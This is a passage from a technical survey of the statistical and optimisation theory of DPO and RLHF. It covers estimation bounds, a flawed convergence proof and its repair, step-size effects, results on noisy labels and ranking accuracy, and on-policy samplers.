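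$$G_{\text{DPO}}=\Theta\left(\frac{\Lambda_P(d_P+1)}{\beta n}+\beta\nu\Lambda_PB^2\right)+D,$$

where $\Lambda_P$ is the analogous quantity for the policy's features and $B$ limits the length of the policy's parameters. The theorem requires the sample to be large enough, the reference policy to be log-linear and the policy's features to be rich enough to express the reward.

The $\beta$ in the denominator comes from converting margins into policy parameters. Margins estimated from the data have squared error of order $d_P/n$. Dividing them by $\beta$ gives the policy parameters, whose squared error is therefore of order $d_P/(\beta^2 n)$. The shortfall in KL-penalised reward is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and for a policy near $\pi^*$ the divergence grows with the square of the parameter error, so the shortfall is of order $d_P/(\beta n)$.

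With 10,000 comparisons, 100 features and $\beta=0.1$, this is 0.1 before constants, which is informative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 10,000 features it is 10, which is too large to be informative. A smaller $\beta$ increases the estimation error but reduces the loss from the penalty. Nika and colleagues balance the two by setting $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes DPO's bound proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ as well. However, the ideal policy's parameters grow like $1/\beta$, so $B$ cannot stay fixed as $\beta$ shrinks.

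They conclude that RLHF does better when rewards need fewer features than policies, or when data are scarce, and that DPO does better on large samples if the reward and policy dimensions are equal. The second conclusion fails in the most direct comparison, where the reward model and the policy use the same features and neither norm bound is active. RLHF's optimal policy then adds $\hat\omega/\beta$ to the reference policy's parameters, where $\hat\omega$ is the vector of estimated reward parameters. The resulting policy parameters also minimise the DPO loss, because they produce the same margins as the estimated reward. Exact minimisation therefore gives the same policy under both methods on any sample, so their errors cannot be of different orders.

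If the best linear reward is wrong by up to $\epsilon$ on some response, the upper bound for RLHF gains a term $2\epsilon$ that more data cannot remove. DPO's extra term is the smaller of $2\epsilon$ and a quantity proportional to $\beta$, so it can vanish if $\beta$ shrinks as the amount of data grows. DPO has this advantage because its policy class can express more than the reward model can. The bounds keep the same form for sequences of decisions with deterministic outcomes, but the policy may need many more features than the reward.

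### What the approximate-optimisation theorems add

The next three theorems replace the exact minimiser with $t$ steps of an algorithm. Theorem 5.1 states that the reward model's squared error relative to the sample's minimiser falls like $(1-1/n)^t$ under projected gradient descent, which moves the parameters back to the nearest point of a ball whenever a step leaves it. Theorem 5.3 makes the corresponding claim for DPO, with a step size of order $1/\beta^2$:

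$$\|\theta_t-\hat\theta\|_\Sigma^2\le O\left(\frac1\beta\Big(1-\frac{\beta}{n}\Big)^t\right).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ minimises the empirical loss in the ball. The squared distance on the left is the average squared difference in log-probability ratios over the compared pairs, so errors that do not affect those pairs do not count. Leaving out the loss due to the penalty, Nika and colleagues add the two kinds of error to obtain

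$$\Theta\left(\frac{d_P}{\beta n}\right)+O\left(\frac1\beta\Big(1-\frac\beta n\Big)^t\right)$$

for DPO. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$, each step multiplies the second term by $0.99999$, and a hundredfold reduction takes about 460,000 steps. With 100 features and all constants equal to one, that is also the point at which the two terms become equal. Each of these steps uses the gradient on the full sample, so the calculation corresponds to 460,000 passes over the data, whereas the DPO runs on UltraFeedback described earlier made three. Practical training takes many cheaper steps on small batches instead, but Vojnovic and colleagues note that standard stochastic gradient descent does not converge linearly.

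For RLHF's second stage, Theorem 5.2 gives an error of order $e^{-(t-1)}/\beta$ for a variant of natural policy gradient, a method that rescales the gradient using the features. The proof contains a constant $C$ that multiplies $t-1$ in the exponent, and the theorem's statement leaves it out. For $Y$ possible responses, it is

$$C=\frac1Y\exp\left(-\frac1\beta-4\Big(B+\frac1\beta\Big)\sqrt Y\right).$$

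With two responses, $\beta=0.1$ and $B=1$, $C$ is about $2\times10^{-32}$, so the bound takes more than $10^{31}$ steps to halve. The algorithm may converge much faster than this bound guarantees.

The theorem also assumes that the feature vectors of all responses to all sampled prompts are linearly independent, which requires at least $nY$ features. Nika and colleagues consider this unrestrictive because one can choose other features. But the assumption makes the feature differences linearly independent too, so a DPO sample with the same features is separable whatever the labels are. With at least $nY$ features, the estimation term $d_P/(\beta n)$ is at least $Y/\beta$, or 20 in this example.

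### A gap in the proof for DPO

The proof of Theorem 5.3 relies on the claim that the DPO loss satisfies the PL condition. The only assumption about the data is that the preferred and rejected responses in each record have different features. The gradient is an average of one vector per record, and the proof bounds its squared length from below by the sum of the squared lengths of those vectors, divided by $n^2$. This bound would be valid if the vectors never pointed in opposing directions, but the assumption is too weak to rule that out.

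The inequality can fail with just two labels. If one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the gradients for their labels at the reference policy are equal and opposite, so the average is zero but the sum of squares is positive. If the inequality held, the gradient would be bounded away from zero everywhere in the ball, and no minimiser could lie inside it. The proof for the reward model uses the same step.

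The theorem's proof is faulty, and the theorem itself is false in general. One counterexample is a comparison graph with $K$ responses in a chain, a uniform reference policy, and two opposite labels on each neighbouring pair, so that $n=2(K-1)$. Every record satisfies the data assumption, and the minimiser is the reference policy. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the average Laplacian is about $\pi^2/K^3$. If training starts with an error in the slowest direction and uses the stated step size, the number of steps needed to reduce the error a hundredfold grows like $K^3$. The theorem's bound on this number grows only like $K$, and its hidden constants do not depend on how the pairs are connected, so the bound fails for a long enough chain whatever those constants are.

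The printed constants do not match the stated $\beta/n$ rate either. Dividing the claimed PL constant by the smoothness constant gives a rate of order $1/(\beta n)$, which would cut the 460,000 steps to about 4,600 for $n=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$. The proof also drops a factor of $\beta$ between two lines, and restoring it gives $1/n$, or about 46,000 steps. All three step counts omit factors exponential in $\beta B$. In the two-response example with 10,000 labels and $B=9.8$, just large enough to contain the ideal policy, the printed constants give about 340 million steps for a hundredfold reduction.

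Strong convexity gives a linear rate without the faulty step. Within the ball, no margin exceeds some size $M$, so the weight of every pair lies between $s=\sigma(M)(1-\sigma(M))$ and $\frac14$. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $zz^\top$, where $z$ is the feature difference in a record. For every direction $v$,

$$\beta^2s\,v^\top\Sigma v\ \le\ v^\top\nabla^2\widehat{\mathcal L}_n\,v\ \le\ \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,v^\top\Sigma v.$$

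Nika and colleagues use a lower bound of this kind at the end of their proof, to convert a small loss into a small distance. It can do more. If training starts in the space spanned by the feature differences, and the ball is centred at zero, the parameters stay in that space. Projection never increases the distance to a point in the ball, so with step size $1/L$

$$\|\theta_t-\hat\theta\|\ \le\ \left(1-4s\,\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}\right)^t\|\theta_0-\hat\theta\|,$$

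where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest non-zero and the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. The sample size does not appear, which makes sense because the loss is an average: duplicating every record leaves both the loss and the path of gradient descent unchanged. In the two-response example with $B=9.8$, the factor is 0.36, as calculated directly, and five steps are enough. The rate does need an assumption that the theorem omits, a lower limit on $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}$. For a tabular policy that is a condition on the comparison graph.

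This repaired rate also holds on separable data, but there the norm bound determines the limit. With one label for A, doubling $B$ from 9.8 to 19.6 doubles the final margin from 1.39 to 2.77, and with step size 1 the parameters reach the boundary in about 890 steps instead of 220. As $B$ grows, $s$ tends to zero and the guaranteed rate disappears. A linear rate inside a ball therefore does not imply that the unrestricted DPO loss has a minimiser.

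### Steps that are too long

All these rates assume a small enough step size. The classical guarantee for a convex loss allows any fixed step below $2/L$. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) studies larger steps. Gradient descent that starts close enough to the minimiser converges for every step below $2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature at the minimiser. This limit can be far higher than $2/L$, since the logistic loss is usually flatter at its minimiser than at zero margin.

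Their toy dataset, with $n-1$ labels one way and one the other, is the running example when $n=5$. For two free scores and $\beta=0.1$, the classical limit is a step size of 400 and the local limit is 625. At 500, gradient descent from the reference policy overshoots to a margin of 3 and then settles at 1.39. At 700, the margin ends up alternating between about 0.76 and 2.41, so the predicted preference for A alternates between 68 and 92 per cent. As the step size increases further, Meng and colleagues find cycles of twice that length, then four times, and eventually chaos.

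A step size below the local limit does not guarantee convergence from every starting point. For a loss with one parameter and non-separable data, gradient descent provably converges from every starting point with steps up to $1/\lambda$. For any larger step up to $2/\lambda$, there is a dataset on which gradient descent enters a cycle from some starting point. With more parameters, such datasets exist even for steps below $1/\lambda$. In one simulation with twelve records, four features and a large step size, a run with large initial parameters settled into a cycle of length two, and a run with small ones settled into a cycle of length eight.

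These results show that cycles can occur, but not that they are common. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) points out that the constructions rely on a few very large examples and asks whether data of equal length would behave better. A tabular policy's feature differences all have the same length, so that mechanism does not carry over directly, but a log-linear policy's feature differences could include a few very large ones.

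On separable data, by contrast, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction with any fixed step size. A step size that works on a unanimous sample can therefore fail after one annotator disagrees. With four labels, all for A, gradient descent with a step size of 700 raises the margin indefinitely. A fifth label, for B, gives the loss a finite minimiser, and gradient descent with the same step size then oscillates around it without converging.

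## What is proved and observed for neural networks

For a log-linear policy, fixed features determine how fast gradient descent converges. A network's features change during training. With infinitesimally small steps, the margin of record $j$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dm_j}{dt}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(-m_i)\,\langle\nabla_\theta m_i,\nabla_\theta m_j\rangle.$$

The inner products of the margin gradients are constant in a log-linear policy, where the eigenvalues of their matrix set the linear convergence rate, but in a network they change with the weights. They can change a lot, even in the toy model whose log-probability ratio is the product $w_1w_2$. If training starts at $w_1=0.1$ and $w_2=0$, the policy equals the uniform reference policy, and the squared length of the margin's gradient is $0.01\beta^2$. When the log-probability ratio reaches its ideal value of 13.9, the squared length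 is about $27.7\beta^2$. The same prediction error then moves the margin about 2,800 times as fast, so a step size that suits the start of training can be far too large near the end.

The loss is also non-convex in the weights, so its curvature may have no positive lower bound and gradient descent may stop at a local minimum. Developers also tend to stop training after a few passes over the data, usually long before it approaches any limit. Sasaki and Sato obtain their maximum-margin result by linearising the network, which removes the changing features and the non-convexity by assumption, but the result still describes very long training.

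### DPO after a short run

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, ask what DPO has learned soon after training starts. They split the network into a mapping $g$, which turns a prompt into the final hidden vector, and the unembedding matrix $W$, which turns that vector into a score for each token. Only $W$ changes during training. Each response is a single token, which they write as a vector $\mathbf y$ with a 1 in that token's position and zeros elsewhere. The normalising constants cancel, so the margin is

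$$r=\beta\,(\mathbf y_w-\mathbf y_l)^\top(W-W_0)\,g(x),$$

where $W_0$ is the reference model's matrix. This margin is linear in $W$. The theorems therefore describe a log-linear policy on top of a network's features, and the loss is convex. They deal with short training but not with changing features or non-convexity.

The data model comes from Anthropic's persona dataset, in which a model reads a statement and answers whether it would say it. For each of $K$ values, such as risk aversion, the hidden vectors of statements that agree with value $i$ form a normally distributed cluster around $b+c_i$, and the vectors of statements that disagree form another around $b-c_i$. All prompts share the component $b$, of length $l_b$. The vectors $c_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to $b$ and to each other. Every prompt in a cluster has the same preferred token and the same rejected token, and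 these two tokens swap roles in the opposite cluster. The sample contains $Q$ prompts from each cluster, or $N=2KQ$ in total.

Let $h_i$ be the hidden vector of the prompt in record $i$, and let $u_i$ be the vector of its preferred token minus that of its rejected token. With $\tau$ as an inverse learning rate, the margins follow

$$\tau\,\frac{dr_j}{dt}=\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_i\sigma(-r_i)\,(u_i\cdot u_j)\,(h_i\cdot h_j).$$

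Training on one record helps the model fit other records from the same cluster, because both products are positive. It also helps the model fit records from the opposite cluster, because the tokens have swapped roles and the hidden vectors point in roughly opposite directions, making both products negative. Without noise or tokens shared by several values, these contributions add up to an initial growth rate of $\beta^2/(K\tau)$. Doubling the number of values halves the rate, because each value then makes up half as much of the average.

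The training theorem allows for noise and a limited amount of token sharing. It bounds every margin from below by $\beta^2t/(8K\tau)$ and from above by $5\beta^2t/(K\tau)$, up to the time

$$\tau_1=\frac{K\tau\log3}{5\beta^2}.$$

Until $\tau_1$, no margin exceeds $\log 3$, so every weight $\sigma(-r_i)$ stays between $\frac14$ and $\frac12$ and the growth rates cannot change much. At $\tau_1$, every training margin is positive, between 0.027 and 1.10, so the model orders every training pair correctly. In the noise-free case, the margin is about 0.21, and the loss has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.59.

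New prompts from the same clusters have nearly the same inner products with the training prompts, so their margins grow in nearly the same way. At $\tau_1$, the probability that a new pair has a margin of zero or less is at most

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}.$$

This bound falls below 5 per cent at about 880 samples per cluster for ten values, 995 for 100 values and 1,108 for 1,000 values. The number of samples per cluster thus grows like $\log K$, and the size of the whole dataset like $K\log K$.

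Im and Li conclude that the number of samples per value must grow logarithmically. But their theorem is an upper bound on the error, so it shows only that this many samples suffice. Its conditions also make the task very easy. The standard deviation of each cluster must be at most $1/(32\sqrt Q)$, about 0.001 at $Q=875$, while the centres of opposite clusters are 2 apart. With clusters this tight, one training prompt per cluster would be enough to order almost every new pair correctly.

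The error bound need not hold if the sample is unlucky. The theorem limits the probability of this to $8KQ^{9/4}e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the smaller of $Q^{3/4}/256$ and a constant multiple of $\sqrt Q$. Im and Li do not specify the constant. For ten values, this limit is above one, and therefore uninformative, until $Q$ reaches about 160,000, even if the constant is large. Im and Li's figure of roughly 875 samples for ten values therefore uses the error bound without accounting for the probability that it fails. An appendix contains a more refined statement, and the true probability of failure may be far smaller.

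### Tests with more values and longer responses

The geometric assumptions fit real embeddings fairly well. For ten personas, Im and Li found that hidden vectors from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had a large shared component. After they subtracted it, the vectors for different personas were nearly perpendicular. The assumption about tokens looks less realistic. It requires that each token appear at most four times among the responses and that no two values use the same pair of tokens. If every persona has the same two answers, as the dataset's yes-or-no question suggests, the data violate this assumption.

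They then trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 personas, once updating only the last layer and once updating the whole network. In both cases, margins grew more slowly with more personas, on both training and test prompts. When the whole network was trained, a linear fit in $K$ explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variance in test error for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. This suggests that the $1/K$ growth rate carries over to networks whose features change during training. The experiment does not test the logarithmic sample requirement. They compared margins after the same number of steps, but the theorem's stopping time grows with $K$, so models with more personas may have had higher error because they trained for too few steps.

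For responses of several tokens, Im and Li derive the growth rate of each token's reward but do not prove a guarantee. The rate still contains inner products between hidden vectors, along with terms that depend on the model's current token probabilities.

### Flipped and uncertain labels

On a separable sample, long training eventually fits wrong labels as well as right ones, but a short run can avoid this. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) extend their method to labels flipped with probability $\varepsilon$ and to uncertain labels, which annotators draw from a Bradley–Terry model with all rewards divided by $\omega$. Their theorem applies to DPO, IPO and the hinge loss.

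Early training tolerates flipped labels because every record has the same weight at the start, so flipping a label reverses that record's update without changing its size. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, the average update keeps the direction of the clean update but is $1-2\varepsilon$ times as large. With a quarter of the labels flipped, learning is half as fast. Random fluctuations in the sample outweigh the remaining signal only when $\varepsilon$ is close to one half.

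The theorem considers one pair of clusters on a sphere and a short initial period. Let $d$ be the dimension of the hidden vectors and $\gamma$ a measure of how concentrated the clusters are. If the clusters are far enough apart and

$$\varepsilon\le\frac12-O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model orders wrongly is at most a constant times $\exp\big(-d\gamma^2/(5(2+\gamma))\big)$. This bound does not depend on $\varepsilon$. With the hidden constant set to one, tolerating 25 per cent of flipped labels takes about 1,000 samples at $\gamma=1$ but about 80,000 at $\gamma=0.1$. The example is relevant because, as Im and Li note, other researchers have raised the concern that popular preference datasets contain more than 25 per cent noise.

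To check the assumption that embeddings lie on a sphere, they measured hidden vectors from Llama-3.1-8B on the persona data. The lengths varied by less than 1 per cent, and the average cosine similarity between a vector and the mean of its cluster was 0.96. This high similarity does not show that opposite clusters are far apart, because a component shared by all prompts would also produce it. They also trained the model with all three losses at different noise levels. The rate at which test accuracy fell with increasing noise depended on the distribution of the embeddings, as the theory predicts.

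### What a positive margin guarantees

In both of Im and Li's theorems, a pair is correct if its margin is above zero, so the theorems guarantee the correct ordering of pairs but not closeness to the ideal policy. In the two-response example with $\beta=0.1$, margins of 0.027, 0.21 and 1.39 are all correct. The corresponding policies write A 57 per cent, 89 per cent and practically 100 per cent of the time, and only the last is the ideal policy.

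Wills and colleagues make the relation precise. They define contextual preference accuracy as the share of labels that agree with the sign of the margin, counting ties as half. If $\mathcal L-\mathcal L^*$ is the excess population loss over the best possible predictor, then the accuracy falls short of its highest possible value by at most

$$\sqrt{2(\mathcal L-\mathcal L^*)}.$$

A nearly optimal loss therefore implies a nearly optimal ordering, but the converse is false. In the example, a margin of 0.027 is enough to reach the highest possible accuracy of 80 per cent, but at that margin the excess loss has fallen only from 0.193 before training to 0.185.

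A positive margin also does not mean that the policy makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one, because the margin measures only the change since the reference policy. No training margin exceeds $\log3$ at Im and Li's stopping time, so the rejected response remains more likely if the reference policy makes it more than $3^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the preferred one. At $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 59,000, but it is only about 8 for the noise-free margin of 0.21.

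### A bound for RLHF with a known reward

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the quantity that RLHF maximises, expected reward minus the KL penalty. The theory covers only policy training, the second stage of RLHF. It assumes the true reward is available for any response, so it leaves out the errors of a reward model fitted to comparisons. The sample size $n$ is the number of prompts.

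The reward is linear in fixed, bounded features $\phi(x,y)$, with true parameter $\theta^*$, and the policy is log-linear in the same features. The ideal policy therefore belongs to the policy class. The objective need not be concave in $\theta$, but its gradient has a simple form:

$$\nabla J_S(\theta)=V_S(\theta)\,(\theta^*-\theta),$$

where $V_S(\theta)$ is the covariance matrix of the features under the current policy, averaged over the training prompts. At a stationary point, $\theta$ can differ from $\theta^*$ only in directions that do not affect the policy on those prompts. Every stationary point is thus a global maximiser, and $\theta^*$ is one of them for every sample. Nothing in this setting corresponds to a file of preference labels whose minimiser is wrong or does not exist.

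The remaining question is how well the policy does on new prompts. If the training prompts cover every direction of the feature space well enough, $\theta^*$ is the only stationary point in a bounded region. This sufficient condition requires at least 2 billion prompts when there are 100 features of length at most one and $\theta^*$ has length at most one. Li and colleagues therefore replace it with a weaker condition, feature coverage, which requires each feature vector to lie in the subspace that the training prompts span, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$.

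They then use algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result on any prompt changes when one training prompt is replaced. A small change means that performance on the training prompts predicts performance on new ones. Up to logarithmic factors, the shortfall from the ideal policy has the following order:

| Policy | Shortfall | Steps needed to match $n^{-1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary point on the sample | $n^{-1/2}$ | – |
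| Gradient ascent, $T$ steps | $T^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}$ | $n^2$ |
| Stochastic gradient ascent, $T$ steps | $T^{-1/8}+n^{-1/2}$ | $n^4$ |

With 10,000 prompts, gradient ascent on the full sample needs $10^8$ steps, and stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt per step, needs $10^{16}$. The bounds apply to the step with the smallest full gradient, but practitioners usually keep the last one. Li and colleagues point out that guarantees for the last step typically need stronger assumptions, such as the PL condition.

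The rate is described as dimension-free, but the bound still depends on dimension through its constants. It contains the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of $V_S$. If the features have length at most $C$ and the prompts span $k$ directions, that eigenvalue is at most $C^2/k$, so the bound grows at least like $\sqrt{k/n}$. In simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions, the dependence on $n$ matched the prediction and the shortfall fell as $T$ increased. The simulations do not test whether feature coverage holds for a language model whose features change during training.

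### How often trained models rank the preferred response first

The 2024 paper *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* compared trained models with the exact optimum. It measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Reward accuracy instead counts the pairs with a positive reward margin.

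The ideal policy's log-probability ratio is the reference policy's ratio plus the log-odds of the preference divided by $\beta$. The reference model and the vote shares are therefore enough to calculate the ideal policy's accuracy without training it. The table gives results on the AlpacaFarm validation data, with the median idealised accuracy over a range of $\beta$. The length-normalised columns divide each log-probability by the response's length, since longer responses tend to have lower probabilities.

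| Model | Observed | Idealised | Observed, length-normalised | Idealised, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The paper explains the gap through the reference model. Let $c$ be the log of the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the preferred response's probability under the reference model. DPO ranks the pair correctly only if its loss on that pair falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ or below. In experiments with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's data, DPO rarely changed a ranking. For Pythia, fewer than 10 per cent of the training pairs that began in the wrong order had switched when validation loss was lowest, although training loss had fallen steadily.

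*FocalPO* (2025) describes DPO's loss as putting more emphasis on pairs that the model has trouble ranking. But that emphasis depends on the margin, which is zero for every pair when training starts. A pair that the reference model badly misranks therefore starts with the same weight as one it ranks correctly.

More recent papers measure different quantities. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models generalise across diverse preferences, found that the implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO had a pairwise accuracy of 55.4 per cent, compared with 70.0 per cent for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a separate reward model. This is reward accuracy, so a reference model that ranks the responses wrongly cannot by itself explain the low score. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on ranked responses, and every ranked-alignment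 method it tested improved the correlation between the model's ordering and the target ordering.

Ordering responses more accurately does not always produce better text. In the second of these studies, a version of DPO for rankings won 68.9 per cent of comparisons with the base model on Llama 3B but only 48.6 per cent on Llama 8B. In the 2024 experiments, Pythia's ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Later, the win rate fell even though ranking accuracy was still rising and the test loss was still decreasing. *AMaPO* (2025) likewise treats ranking accuracy as a predictor of performance only within a certain KL distance from the reference model.

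### Optimisation, stopping time, data and model class

Several causes can keep a pair in the wrong order. The next table, for $\beta=0.1$, separates the exact optimum from the path towards it. The third column gives the share of annotators who must prefer the response for the ideal policy to rank it first. The last column gives the number of steps of size 1 that the two-parameter example needs when all recorded labels agree.

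| Reference log-ratio $c$ favouring the rejected response | Loss needed | Share of annotators needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 62% | 57 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 73% | 136 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 88% | 420 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 99.3% | 7,600 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 99.995% | 1.1 million |

If 80 per cent of annotators prefer a response and $c=20$, the ideal policy ranks the pair wrongly, so the error does not come from the optimiser. Lowering $\beta$ changes the optimum more than it speeds up training. At $c=50$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the share of annotators needed for the ideal policy to rank the pair correctly from 99.3 to 62 per cent, but gradient descent still needs about 5,700 steps.

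Early stopping is the most likely explanation for Pythia's low accuracy on training pairs. The paper reports that ranking accuracy did not improve substantially until far past the point of lowest validation loss. This suggests that gradient descent could correct many more rankings and was not stuck at a poor local minimum. Training longer would have raised ranking accuracy but worsened the fit to new comparisons. How early validation loss begins to rise depends on the data as well as the optimiser, so more or cleaner labels might have allowed longer training.

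Noisy labels also make the idealised accuracies too high a standard. The calculation treats the recorded vote shares as the true preference rates and replaces unanimous votes with a share just below one. If the true rate is 80 per cent and each pair has one label, a policy that always favours the response most people prefer will disagree with 20 per cent of the labels without making a mistake.

The model class can cause errors even when optimisation is exact, as in the earlier example of short, medium and long answers. The size of these errors depends on how often each pair is compared in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* considers three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a policy that gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. When 50 of 60 comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO gives the second response,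 which is the best, a probability of only 21 per cent, and expected reward falls from 1 to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, that probability is 48 per cent, and expected reward rises from 1 to 1.17.

This diagnosis is not possible for the released models in the AlpacaFarm comparison, because their developers may have trained them on different preferences and the comparison does not include their training losses or their accuracy on their own training pairs. Continuing each run on its original data could separate the causes. If the training loss kept falling and rankings switched, the original run had stopped early. If the loss levelled off well above the lowest value the labels allow, either the optimiser or the model class would be responsible, and training a larger model on the same pairs could help tell them apart.

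## Collecting new comparisons during training

Developers often generate new responses from the policy while it trains, have a person or a reward model label them, and continue training on those labels. This on-policy training can supply comparisons that a fixed dataset lacks. In the earlier sample with a single label for A over B, the policy with one shared parameter $\theta$ moved its probability to C, which no annotator had seen. Once the policy writes C 95 per cent of the time, about 9 per cent of the pairs drawn from it compare A with C. If annotators prefer A, their labels push $\theta$ back down. With one label for A over B and one for A over C, the margins are $\beta\theta$ and $-\beta\theta$, so the sample is no longer separable and the loss has a finite minimiser at $\theta=0$.

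The sampling distribution $\mu$ affects the gradient in two ways. For a tabular policy and pairs of independent draws from $\mu$, the population DPO loss gives

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_y}=2\beta\,\mu(y)\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\big[p^*(y\succ y')-\sigma(m(y,y'))\big].$$

The factor $\mu(y)$ makes updates larger for responses that appear often, and the weights $\mu(y')$ determine how much each opponent counts towards a response's win rate. If $\mu$ is the current policy, the loss changes after every update. Implementations treat $\mu$ as a constant when differentiating the loss, so the updates need not be gradient descent on any fixed loss.

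Kim, Bai and colleagues prove that a response's score rises if its true win rate exceeds the predicted one, and stays the same if the response never appears in the data. They state this result in terms of probability, but in the tabular example C lost probability even though its score never changed.

On-policy sampling can also make comparisons between different responses rarer. In the running example, with exact gradients and a step size of 200, the log-probability ratio of A to B rises to 6 after one on-policy step. The policy then generates A 99.75 per cent of the time, so only about one pair in 200 contains both responses. The second step increases the log-probability ratio by only 0.03, although the minimiser is at 13.9.

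### How the sampler changes the convergence rate

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, compare samplers for a tabular policy with exact gradients. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and rewards between 0 and 1. Let $s_y$ be the implied reward of response $y$, so that $m(y,y')=s_y-s_{y'}$. With $K$ responses and their step size of $1/(\beta^2K)$, each update is

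$$s_y\leftarrow s_y+\frac1K\sum_{y'}w(y,y')\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))-\sigma(m(y,y'))\big].$$

Uniform sampling gives every pair the weight $w=4$. Their mixed sampler draws some pairs uniformly. For the rest, it draws one response with probability proportional to $e^{s_y}$ and the other with probability proportional to $e^{-s_y}$. After a rescaling of the gradient, the weight becomes

$$w=2+e^{m}+e^{-m}=\frac{1}{\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))}.$$

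Pairs with large margins contribute little curvature, so the mixed sampler compensates by drawing them more often. If a margin $m$ is wrong by a small amount $\delta$, the predicted preference is wrong by about $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))\,\delta$. Multiplying the preference error by $w$ gives $\delta$ plus a term of order $\delta^2$. With this step size, the terms proportional to $\delta$ cancel, leaving only terms of order $\delta^2$. Each update is in effect a step of Newton's method on the loss with the sampler held fixed, which corrects for curvature.

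After $T$ steps from the reference policy, the largest error in any margin is at most $0.588^T$ with uniform sampling and $0.611^{2^T-1}$ with the mixed sampler. The second rate is quadratic, so each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits near the optimum. A variant that uses the true rewards in place of the current margins has the bound $0.5^{2^T-1}$, but nobody knows those rewards in advance.

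Shi and colleagues use three responses with rewards 0, 1/3 and 1 to show that uniform sampling can limit convergence to a linear rate. The table shows both updates on this example.

| Step | Largest margin error, uniform sampling | Largest margin error, mixed sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.00000007 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | about $10^{-15}$ |

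The first steps agree because every margin starts at zero, where both samplers have weight 4. The theorem assumes unlimited labels at every step, since an exact gradient requires the true preference rate of every pair. With 10,000 labels on a pair whose rewards differ by 1, the estimated margin has a standard deviation of about 0.02. Uniform sampling gets within that distance of the exact answer in two steps, so the difference in later steps matters little in practice. Equal weights would help more with larger reward differences, as in the ten-response example in the section on convergence rates, but the theorem does not cover them.

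Shi and colleagues prove that, with noisy gradients, the mixed samplers reach an accuracy set by the noise. They assume that the error in each gradient entry, divided by $\beta K$, has a noise scale $\varepsilon$ below 1/576 and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. After about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, the root-mean-square error of every margin is at most $14\varepsilon$.

For two responses whose rewards differ by 1, keeping the noise this small requires roughly 300,000 labels at the first step and 500,000 near the optimum. Six steps then guarantee an error of at most about 0.024. Exactly minimising the loss on a single batch of 300,000 labels would estimate the margin to within about 0.004.

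Noise can also make the correction for curvature overshoot. If the true margin is 1 but noise has pushed the current margin to 5, the mixed sampler's next step would take it to about $-34$. To prevent this, the noisy version rejects some pairs whose margin is larger than 1, which limits the weight to 5.1 and moves the margin to 3.7 instead. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a corresponding theorem holds for uniform sampling.

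For language models, the mixed sampler is approximated by combining the token scores of the current and reference policies. The same reward model labels the responses and evaluates the trained policy. After three rounds on the Safe-RLHF dataset, the policy trained with the mixed sampler beat the reference model on 80.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 78.3 per cent for ordinary on-policy DPO and 73.3 per cent for sampling from the reference policy. On a second dataset, the figures were 84.4, 83.5 and 79.0 per cent, and the gap between the first two was smaller than the variation between training runs.

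Most of the improvement thus came from sampling the current policy at all. The convergence theorem cannot explain this part, because Shi and colleagues treat both simpler methods as uniform sampling with different base distributions.

### Better coverage from one round to the next

Under the assumptions of the infinite-data theorem, with full-support sampling and a fixed reference policy, exact minimisation gives the ideal policy in the first round. New samples can therefore help only when the data are finite or the optimisation is incomplete.

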